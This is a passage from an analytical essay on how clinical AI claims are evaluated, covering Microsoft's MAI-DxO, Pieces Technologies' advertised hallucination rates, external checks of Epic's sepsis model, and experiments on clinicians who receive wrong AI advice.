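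However, a single paper was enough to meet this standard, even if the vendor wrote it and it showed only that the software gives the same measurement twice. The share of products with a paper on something beyond accuracy, such as effects on radiologists' readings, treatment, patients' health or costs, rose from 18% to 31%. Fewer than half of the newer papers were independent of the vendor. Companies must give regulators clinical evidence to get the CE mark, but the public cannot see it, which is Burrell's opacity through secrecy applied to the evidence instead of the model. Some of the products without papers may therefore have better support than outsiders can tell.

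The claims have held up best in breast screening. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI alone was "non-inferior" to two radiologists reading each mammogram, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. AI with one radiologist did better than two radiologists, according to *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*. Antonissen and colleagues cite two later studies, MASAI and PRAIM, as strong real-world evidence for AI in breast screening, but warn that few other areas of radiology have similar evidence. One reason to trust the ScreenTrustCAD result is that the trial compared AI with two radiologists, which is how many screening programs already read mammograms.

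### Exam marks and agreement rates

Accurate claims can still mislead, and exam scores are the most common example. Exam questions come with the relevant facts already selected and usually list the right answer among the options. Real patients may forget when their pain started or mention the important symptom only as they are leaving, and chatbots perform much worse with such patients than on exam questions.

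Babylon, a British company that offered a symptom-checking chatbot, announced in 2018 that its software had beaten the average pass mark on questions like those in the exam for general practitioners. Doctors' groups objected that this result did not show the software could safely assess patients. The company collapsed in 2023 for financial reasons, so its collapse is not evidence for or against the claim.

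Researchers often evaluated IBM's Watson for Oncology by measuring how frequently it agreed with local cancer doctors. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite agreement of 33% in Denmark and 12% for stomach cancer in China. These figures are bad for a product meant to give expert advice, but agreement is a poor measure of accuracy. Agreement could be low because Danish and Chinese hospitals follow different guidelines from American ones, and a program that agreed with every doctor would repeat their mistakes.

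### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

In June 2025 Microsoft announced the AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. King and Nori (2025) wrote in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of published cases, "a rate more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians".

In the technical paper *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into games. The player gets two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions or orders tests until ready to name a disease. A second LLM holds the full case file and reveals only what the player asks for. If the player orders a test that the original doctors never did, the second LLM invents a plausible result. A third LLM scores the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a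 4 or 5 counts as correct.

MAI-DxO prompts one LLM to act as five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one challenges the leading theory, one watches the cost, and one checks for mistakes. The most accurate version runs several of these panels and combines their answers.

The human participants were 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists. They got 19.9% right, so the fourfold figure is correct. But they could not use search engines, LLMs or any other online medical source, and they could not ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist, as a family doctor who suspects a rare cancer would ordinarily refer the patient to an oncologist.

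Microsoft had good reason to ban search, since the cases are online and a doctor could have found the answers. Unpublished cases would have solved this problem. King and Nori mention the restriction near the end of their announcement and defend it as allowing a fair comparison with "raw human performance". Unaided performance is reasonable to measure, but patients don't normally depend on it.

*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a different model, RaDaR, which gives some idea of how much the usual tools matter. The trial randomly assigned 84 doctors in 28 hospitals to diagnose rare diseases with internet search alone or with search plus RaDaR. All of them first tried without help, and 76 finished.

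| Group | Correct without help | Correct with help |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 11.5% | 28.0% |
| Search and RaDaR | 13.3% | 49.4% |

Doctors using RaDaR were 1.8 times as accurate as doctors using a search engine. A comparison with unaided doctors, which Microsoft used for its own system, would have shown a nearly fourfold improvement. The smaller figure is still a large benefit, and it is the one a hospital needs. The trial did not randomize search itself, so some of the rise in accuracy from 11.5% without search to 28.0% with it could have another cause. The same ratio can't be applied to Microsoft's doctors, who had more experience and different cases. However, when doctors with RaDaR were wrong, they reported high confidence 65.9% of the time, against 27.1% for doctors with search alone.

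Microsoft's announcement also promised lower testing costs than doctors. Dividing the cost per case by the share correct shows what each correct diagnosis cost:

| Player | Correct | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 | about $14,900 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | about $10,000 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, cheaper version | 79.9% | $2,396 | about $3,000 |
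| MAI-DxO on o3, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 | about $8,400 |

The 85% accuracy and the lower cost come from different versions of the system. The most accurate version spent more than twice as much per case as the doctors, though less per correct diagnosis. The table also shows that o3 alone was almost four times as accurate as the doctors, so most of the headline advantage comes from o3 and a smaller part from Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors.

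Every patient in the cases was seriously ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives, as they acknowledge. A system that diagnosed a rare disease in everyone would not be penalized for it on these cases, but in a clinic where most patients have colds or back pain, it would send people for unnecessary biopsies. Newer LLMs would probably outperform o3 on the same cases, but the test would still not show how well they would perform in such a clinic.

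A rival team has since tried MAI-DxO on MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records. *GraphDx* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO's scores were low and erratic, and that its test costs were $1,497, compared with $340 for the team's own system. The team had an obvious interest in the result and used other LLMs, such as DeepSeek-V3, in place of o3. These findings are therefore weak evidence that MAI-DxO fails on ordinary records, though Microsoft's study provides no evidence that it works on them.

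Microsoft's announcement does call the system a research demonstration, say that it is not approved for clinical use, and ask for testing in real clinics. The press coverage was less careful. Fortune (2025) repeated the fourfold figure and wrongly added that the system was trained using the US medical licensing exam. Microsoft had prompted existing models, not trained them.

### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

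Pieces Technologies, based near Dallas, sells software that uses generative AI to summarize patients' records and draft clinical notes. In September 2024 it settled with the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, over how it had advertised the software's accuracy. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and Pieces had recently announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries for its clients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

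The advertised figures concerned hallucinations, which are false or misleading statements that a generative model produces. McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG’s Landmark AI Settlement* lists a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equal. At that rate, 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe errors.

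Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the state alleged the figures were "likely inaccurate" and that the advertising "may have violated" the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Office of the Texas Attorney General went further in its press release, announcing that Pieces "made deceptive claims". No court ruled on the allegations. Pieces denied wrongdoing, and told Healthcare Dive that it supports more regulation of clinical generative AI and had signed the agreement in good faith to advance that discussion.

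Pieces paid nothing, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, but accepted conditions on its future marketing. It agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure that hospital staff understand how far to rely on those products. Its disclosures about accuracy measures must be clear and conspicuous (Holland & Knight, 2024). Unusually, these terms address both hype and limited understanding.

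The company's checking process helps to explain why such a low rate is hard to interpret. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the system picks random summaries, a second AI compares them with the medical record and flags possible severe hallucinations, and a physician reviews the flagged ones. If the second AI misses an error, the physician never sees it. For the summaries that go through this process, and assuming that the physician's judgments are correct,

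$$\text{measured rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{share of severe errors that the second AI flags}$$

If the second AI caught only one severe error in ten, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would look like 1 in 100,000. Even if it caught all of them, the company would still decide what counts as severe. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with LLMs and found factual error rates of roughly 26% to 36%. This doesn't contradict Pieces's claim, since most factual errors are presumably not severe, but accurately reported error rates can differ widely when they use different definitions of an error.

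Paxton's office invoked a law against deceptive advertising, so it did not have to prove that a false summary had hurt a patient. The settlement is therefore reasonable evidence that Pieces had not backed up its numbers to the state's satisfaction, but it gives no reason to think that any doctor trusted a summary because of them.

### Twenty minutes or nine percent

Software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes has some of the better evidence in clinical AI, but how large the benefit appears depends on which figure is cited. In *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* (2026), a commentary published by the National Academy of Medicine, Estiri cites studies covering more than 2.5 million uses, which found savings of about 20 minutes a day and less burnout. Reiter, in *AI for Healthcare*, calls the impact disappointing and cites a 2025 study in which the best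 such tool cut writing time by 9.5%.

Both could be right. If a 9.5% cut in writing time saves a doctor 20 minutes a day, that doctor must have been spending three and a half hours a day on notes. Reiter is thinking of clinicians who spend a tenth of their time on reports, or about 48 minutes of an eight-hour day. The same cut would save them less than five minutes. A hospital can't tell which figure applies without knowing how long its own doctors spend writing.

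Estiri argues more broadly that many hospitals have bought AI to keep up with a market story, using money and staff time that could have gone to care that works. He predicts a market correction, but much of his evidence comes from surveys of companies in general, so it is of little use for judging hospitals. His questions for hospital managers are more useful. He asks whether they have ever turned down a system that worked technically but lacked clinical evidence, and whether they can check a vendor's claims on their own patients.

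## Local checks of models already in use

A hospital can check a vendor's claims without seeing inside the model by comparing the model's scores with its own patients' outcomes. Many hospitals never do this. The best-documented findings from such a check concern Epic's sepsis prediction model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted with no independent evidence that it worked.

### What Epic reported and what Michigan found

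Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection, in which the organs start to fail. One in three patients who die in a hospital has it, according to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Quick treatment matters, but doctors often can't tell developing sepsis from other illnesses. In 2018 Epic released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's documentation gave the model an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

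Hospitals had little means of examining that figure. The obstacle was the model's secrecy, not its complexity, since it was a logistic regression like the Stanford deterioration score. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that researchers worried about the proprietary model's opacity. Epic gave customers its accuracy figures in confidential documents that had not been peer reviewed (HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) quotes the complaint). A careful buyer could still have found a warning in Aquino's 2019 report that Epic's own results showed a positive predictive value of only 16% at a low alert threshold.

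Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran the check at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. With the alert threshold at 6, their counts give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
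| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and set off an alert in 18% of all stays. Sepsis was present in 843 of the 6,971 stays with alerts, so a clinician who checked only one alert per stay would check about 8.3 for each true case. A clinician who re-evaluated the patient at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, would need 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

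Even the true alerts were mostly unnecessary, because 660 of the 843 patients whom the model correctly flagged received antibiotics in time anyway. An alert might have helped the other 183, who account for one in every 38 alerts.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the conclusions. A spokesperson said that the system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and that Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false positives. A low threshold does have that effect, but with a higher one the model would have missed even more cases than the 67% it did, and its AUROC would still have been 0.63.

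Epic has a better defense in how it defined sepsis. It trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and counted the illness as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it starts. A study at Prisma Health in South Carolina supports him. It used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis in about 11,500 hospital stays and got an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

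So Epic's figure was probably accurate for the question Epic had asked. But hospitals were buying the model for early warning, and a model can give no early warning and still be very good at recognizing patients whom doctors are already treating for sepsis.

### Alerts that arrive after the doctor has acted

The original model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. When a doctor who suspected sepsis ordered antibiotics, the order raised the score, so the alert went to a doctor who had already acted. At five hospitals in the UCHealth system in Colorado, the score reached its threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test, a common step when they suspect sepsis.

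A later University of Michigan study of 77,000 hospitalized adults measured how much of the model's accuracy came from this, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The AUROC was 0.62 when the researchers used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that it fell to 0.53 when they used only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. When they excluded every prediction made after clinicians had recognized the illness, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

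This test is hard because it removes the predictions about patients whose sepsis was obvious and keeps the ones made when the least information was available. A late alert may also have some value, if the doctor who ordered the blood culture was then called away to another patient. But this test measures what a hospital paying for early detection wants to know. Epic told Becker's that other organizations had published on the model's benefits under different workflows, which doesn't address the model's performance on this test.

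### The rebuilt model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. A 2025 evaluation of 35,076 emergency department visits found an AUROC of 0.90. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) then tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROCs there were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. Epic's own tests had found 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the model did about as well as the company said. The old version, run in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

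Most of the alerts are still false. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, roughly double the share for the old model. That threshold was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could catch a very different share of cases. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases were also excluded from the test because they began in the first hour, before a blood count was available, when Epic advises against using the score. Counting those cases as missed lowers the sensitivity there to about 42%, though many of those patients were presumably so ill on arrival that nobody needed a model to identify them.

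When a hospital tests a model already in use, the model's own alerts can distort the results. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the study may count the patient as a sepsis case and the alert as a success. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to the new version, which is reassuring, but their hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

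Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. The same scores gave an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under Sepsis-3, the definition that gave 0.89, the AUROC dropped to 0.75 when they kept only predictions from before the first lactate order. That is far better than the old model did in a similar test, though some of this model's accuracy still seems to come from the doctors.

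The AUROC of 0.89 also includes many easy comparisons. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Among emergency patients admitted to the hospital, the AUROC was 0.75. The model may get some of its score from identifying patients who are well enough to go home, just as the pneumonia model in New York got much of its score from identifying the hospital.

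### Counting patients or counting alerts

All the headline figures for the new model count each hospital stay once. Researchers typically take each patient's highest score and check whether patients with sepsis scored higher than the rest. But a nurse receives many scores during a stay, and any of them can set off an alert. The model looks worse when researchers check every prediction against what happened in the next few hours.

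| Evaluation | Version of the model | AUROC per stay | AUROC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | Adjusted to each site | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 (next 12 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | Trained on local patients | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) |
| Tuttle and colleagues | As Epic supplies it | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |

The last row comes from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) that covers 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals around Boston. At the threshold Epic suggests for a first evaluation, there were 6 false alerts for every true one when counted by stay, and 24 when counted by prediction. They argue that counting by stay, the usual method, is lopsided. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, so they had few chances to set off a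 false alert. Patients with sepsis stayed a median of 6.8 days, and the method leaves out alerts they set off long before they developed sepsis.

Their 0.62 is much lower than the other two per-prediction figures, and the lack of local training may be only part of the reason. They calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. Most sepsis appears soon after arrival, so a model can raise its pooled AUROC a lot just by giving higher scores to recently arrived patients. Comparing patients at the same hour of their stay removes that advantage.

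The two teams also disagree, in effect, about repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing them for a time after the first one, which greatly reduced the total number of alerts in their data. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms blocked later, correct ones. A skeptic might not take 0.53 at face value as a measure of danger, since a nurse who has seen one alert may keep watching the patient. Neither dataset can show whether nurses do this.

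Lead time can also be misleading, because the Sepsis-3 criteria may date the onset of sepsis too late. In the four-system study, correct alerts came a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patient met those criteria. But in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the official onset. An alert two hours before that onset would come five hours after the clinicians, on average, would have started treatment.

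The rebuilt model is much harder to follow than the old one, but it was more accurate at every site, which is some evidence against the view that complexity causes errors. It doesn't refute Rudin, because the two models also differed in training and local adjustment. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic's customers can now get full details of how the company developed the model.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study published a bad result for the old model, more than 100 health care organizations still used it. Some may have good local reasons for this, since its accuracy varied widely between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model performed worse at those where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

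### A model that predicted cost instead of need

Choosing the wrong thing to predict can also put one group of patients at a disadvantage. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial model that a large academic hospital used to pick patients for a program of extra care. The program was for people with complex health needs, but the model predicted each patient's costs for the coming year. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically.

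The model did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the cutoff for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this gap in illness would raise the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

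They could find this because they had the model's inputs and scores, and the patients' later health and costs. A hospital that checked only whether the model predicted costs would have passed it. Reading the formula might not have helped, since it did not include race and the fault lay in what it was predicting. Secrecy about the data and the target therefore mattered more than secrecy about the formula. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

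The study is strong evidence that the model would pass over sicker Black patients. It doesn't show how many of them got worse as a result. That number would depend on how much the program helps and whether their doctors referred them anyway.

### Summaries of a small part of the record

A generative tool is harder to check than a risk score, because researchers have to compare each statement with the patient's record. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki and colleagues checked Epic IP Insights this way at a seven-hospital health system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results. The tool had produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters. The researchers built a second AI system to split each summary into single factual statements and look for invented ones. They developed it on 30 summaries, checked it against physicians on 5 more,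 and ran it on the remaining 671.

The detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements, or about seven per summary. It had disagreed with the physicians on about 9 of the 295 statements in the check. If that error rate held throughout, the true figure would be between about 9% and 15%, but the check covered only five summaries, which is very little evidence for assuming so. Yesil Science's claim that nearly one in eight facts "was fabricated" is too confident. The flags also don't show how many of the errors could affect treatment.

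The summaries drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes. That percentage doesn't show whether the other notes contained anything important, and hospital notes repeat each other so much that a tool could safely skip many of them. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports that an earlier Epic tool at UC San Diego used only certain types of note and had a tight limit on how much text it could handle.

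The tool was also inconsistent. When it regenerated a summary, the new version had the same meaning as the old one only 37.9% of the time. This makes a summary harder to contest, because the mistake may be gone, or a different one may have appeared, by the time someone checks.

Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking, and 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient. Given these error rates, more than half were right to be wary, but a large minority were too comfortable relying on the tool.

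Errors look worse in some studies of other tools than in others, partly because the errors are counted differently. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewers found invented or inaccurate content in 3.4% of 1,469 responses from an advice tool for African primary care. This figure is a share of whole responses, which partly explains why it looks far lower than an average of seven flagged statements per summary. One type of error was treating an oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal in Nairobi, where the altitude makes it normal.

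Two pilots give some idea of how doctors use AI-written hospital summaries. At NYU Langone, residents edited a smaller share of AI drafts than of physician-written ones, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. In a Stanford pilot, physicians used the AI's text in 57% of 384 discharges (epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026)). Burnout decreased although the doctors saved no time, and TechTarget reports that omissions remained the biggest problem.

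### From errors to injuries

A local check can measure how often a model is wrong on real patients, but it usually can't show that an error hurt someone. The old Epic model missed 1,709 sepsis cases in Michigan, for example, and about 60% of those patients got antibiotics in time anyway. The other 680 or so were treated late, and some of them may well have died because of the delay. But they might have waited just as long in a hospital with no model. To blame the model, one would have to show that a doctor relaxed because there was no alert, or was busy with one of the 6,128 false alerts.

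A local check of a sepsis model can miscount both its successes and its failures, depending on how the check defines sepsis. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before any organ fails, the patient may never meet the definition, and the check then counts the alert as a false alarm. If the definition requires cultures and antibiotics, the check doesn't count a septic patient whom both the model and the doctors missed.

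Measuring a model's effect on patients requires comparing them with similar patients treated without it. Prisma Health compared deaths before and after it turned on the sepsis alerts, and Epic cites the result, a 4% reduction in mortality among sepsis patients. This is weak evidence because hospitals that introduce sepsis alerts often improve sepsis care in other ways at the same time.

At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested the original Epic model by randomly assigning 598 emergency patients to usual care or to usual care plus a sepsis flag in the record and a message to a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and 3.0 hours without it, and the patients with the flag spent more days alive and out of the hospital. The pharmacist's involvement may explain much of the benefit. But a model that did badly in Michigan was still part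 of a program that helped patients in Cleveland. A low AUROC at one hospital is therefore a reason to test the whole program there, but it is not enough to conclude that the model is hurting people.

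## Experiments on clinicians who receive wrong AI advice

Hospital records can show that an alert was wrong, but they rarely show whether the doctor would have acted differently without it. Researchers can test this by picking cases with known answers, controlling what advice each clinician sees, and deliberately making some of it wrong. Clinicians who follow the wrong advice may be showing automation bias.

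### How the experiments work

In the full design, clinicians judge some cases alone, some with correct advice and some with wrong advice. Suppose they get 70% right alone, 80% right with correct advice and 50% right with wrong advice. Correct advice then gains them 10 points and wrong advice costs them 20. If a share *w* of the advice is wrong, the average change in accuracy is

$$(1 - w) \times \text{gain} - w \times \text{loss}$$

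This is zero when *w* equals gain / (gain + loss), which is one third in the example. The clinicians would do better with the model if it was wrong less than a third of the time.

The calculation needs a group of clinicians or a set of cases without advice. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes an experiment in Japan that included such a group. It randomly assigned 22 physicians to diagnose 16 written cases with or without a model's list of ten possible diseases. The list contained the right disease in eight cases but not in the other eight.

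Many experiments leave out cases without AI advice because busy doctors will only review a limited number. These experiments can measure how much more accurate doctors are with correct advice than with wrong advice, but not how much of that difference comes from correct advice helping and how much from wrong advice hurting. For example, a doctor who misses a collapsed lung after wrong advice might have missed it without any advice.

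### Wrong advice on X-rays and mammograms

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, which was accurate for six cases and inaccurate for two. The radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower when the advice was inaccurate, and the other doctors' accuracy was about 38 points lower.

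Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. This label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Apparent automation bias may therefore be largely a tendency to follow any advice. The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as often, so a radiologist who says she distrusts AI is not necessarily less likely to follow its wrong advice.

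The study calls doctors "susceptible" if they got both cases with inaccurate advice wrong. Among radiologists, 28% got both wrong and 28% got both right, which implies that they were right in about half of these cases. Among the other doctors, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right, which implies that they were right in about 38%. The label "susceptible" is too strong, because if every radiologist had an even chance of being right on each case, a quarter of them would get both wrong by chance.

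The gap was even larger in a German-led experiment with mammograms. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The category largely determines whether a woman has a biopsy or just another scan in a few months. A supposed AI system suggested the correct category for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. It then suggested a wrong one for 12 of the remaining 40.

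| Radiologists | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested its staff only on correct advice would not learn who was at risk of following wrong advice. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists resisted it best but still made errors more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

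In a newer eye-tracking study, radiologists looked at the cancer less often and for less time when the AI wrongly marked a mammogram as clear, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This helps explain such errors. Their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Telling radiologists to use their own judgment will not help much if they barely look at the tumor, because they have not gathered the evidence they need.

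Most other research on experience has similar results. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found much lower odds of automation bias among residents with more training (odds ratio 0.09), but it included only 20 residents, who read text descriptions instead of images. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, found that experts may also benefit less from AI advice, although the results were mixed. This makes sense because experts make fewer mistakes for a model to correct. Junior doctors may therefore benefit most on average from a model that is usually right, but also be harmed most when it is wrong.

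### Doctors with AI training

Teaching clinicians about AI is a popular remedy. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The physicians worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (OpenAI's GPT-4o model). One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, specified that assessors would grade the answers without knowing which group a physician was in. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants used ChatGPT.

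The physicians who received the errors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 21). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training does not fully protect doctors from wrong AI advice. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so some of the 14-point difference could be help that the second group missed rather than harm from the errors.

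Fluent text may make a wrong suggestion harder to doubt. Gaube and colleagues found that doctors who relied on inaccurate advice felt less confident in their diagnosis, and a hospital could treat that doubt as a cue to seek a second opinion. But in the trial of the rare-disease model RaDaR, doctors who had the model's help were more often confident when they were wrong. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute this contrast to fluent text alone.

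Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned physicians to use either conventional resources or those resources plus an LLM. Physicians without the LLM scored 74% and those with it scored 76%, but the LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. So the physicians who had the LLM rejected or didn't ask for a lot of help that would have improved their answers. Warning doctors to be more skeptical could make this worse. They need to tell right advice from wrong, which is harder than adjusting how much they trust a model overall.

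### A biased model with and without heat maps

If clinicians miss a model's errors because the model is opaque, showing them the basis of a wrong prediction should help. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of this idea. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

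Each clinician judged two cases without a model, then six with a model's predictions. Three of the predictions came from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that, for the model that relied on age, the map highlighted bones instead of lungs because bone density is a clue to age.

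Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model's prediction | Change without heat map | Change with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions did harm mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose diseases the patients did not have. The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, a difference that chance could easily explain (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The researchers had chosen maps whose faults they considered obvious. Sarah Jabbour said in comments published by The Hospitalist that she had expected participants to notice these faults, but that this "was surprisingly not the case".

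Heat maps may still help somewhat. At the top of the confidence interval, 7.2 points, they would offset almost two-thirds of the damage. But the result rules out that they would offset all of it, at least for clinicians like these, who had a median age of 34 and were filling in an online survey. An imaging specialist might have questioned a pneumonia model's heat map that highlighted the spine.

The break-even formula applies to this study because it has an unaided baseline. Without heat maps, the gain of 2.9 points and the loss of 11.3 cancel out when the biased model supplies 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%, of the predictions. With heat maps, the share is about 33%. Both figures are rough because the estimates behind them are imprecise. If a hospital's model is biased against one patient in ten, average accuracy could therefore improve while those patients get worse care.

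The heat maps probably failed because reading one takes knowledge that most clinicians lack. To spot the error, clinicians had to realize that the model had relied on the colored area, that bones carry information about age, and that relying on age in this way was a mistake. The first requires knowledge of the software and the other two require reasoning about shortcuts, which few medical schools teach.

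### Other kinds of explanation

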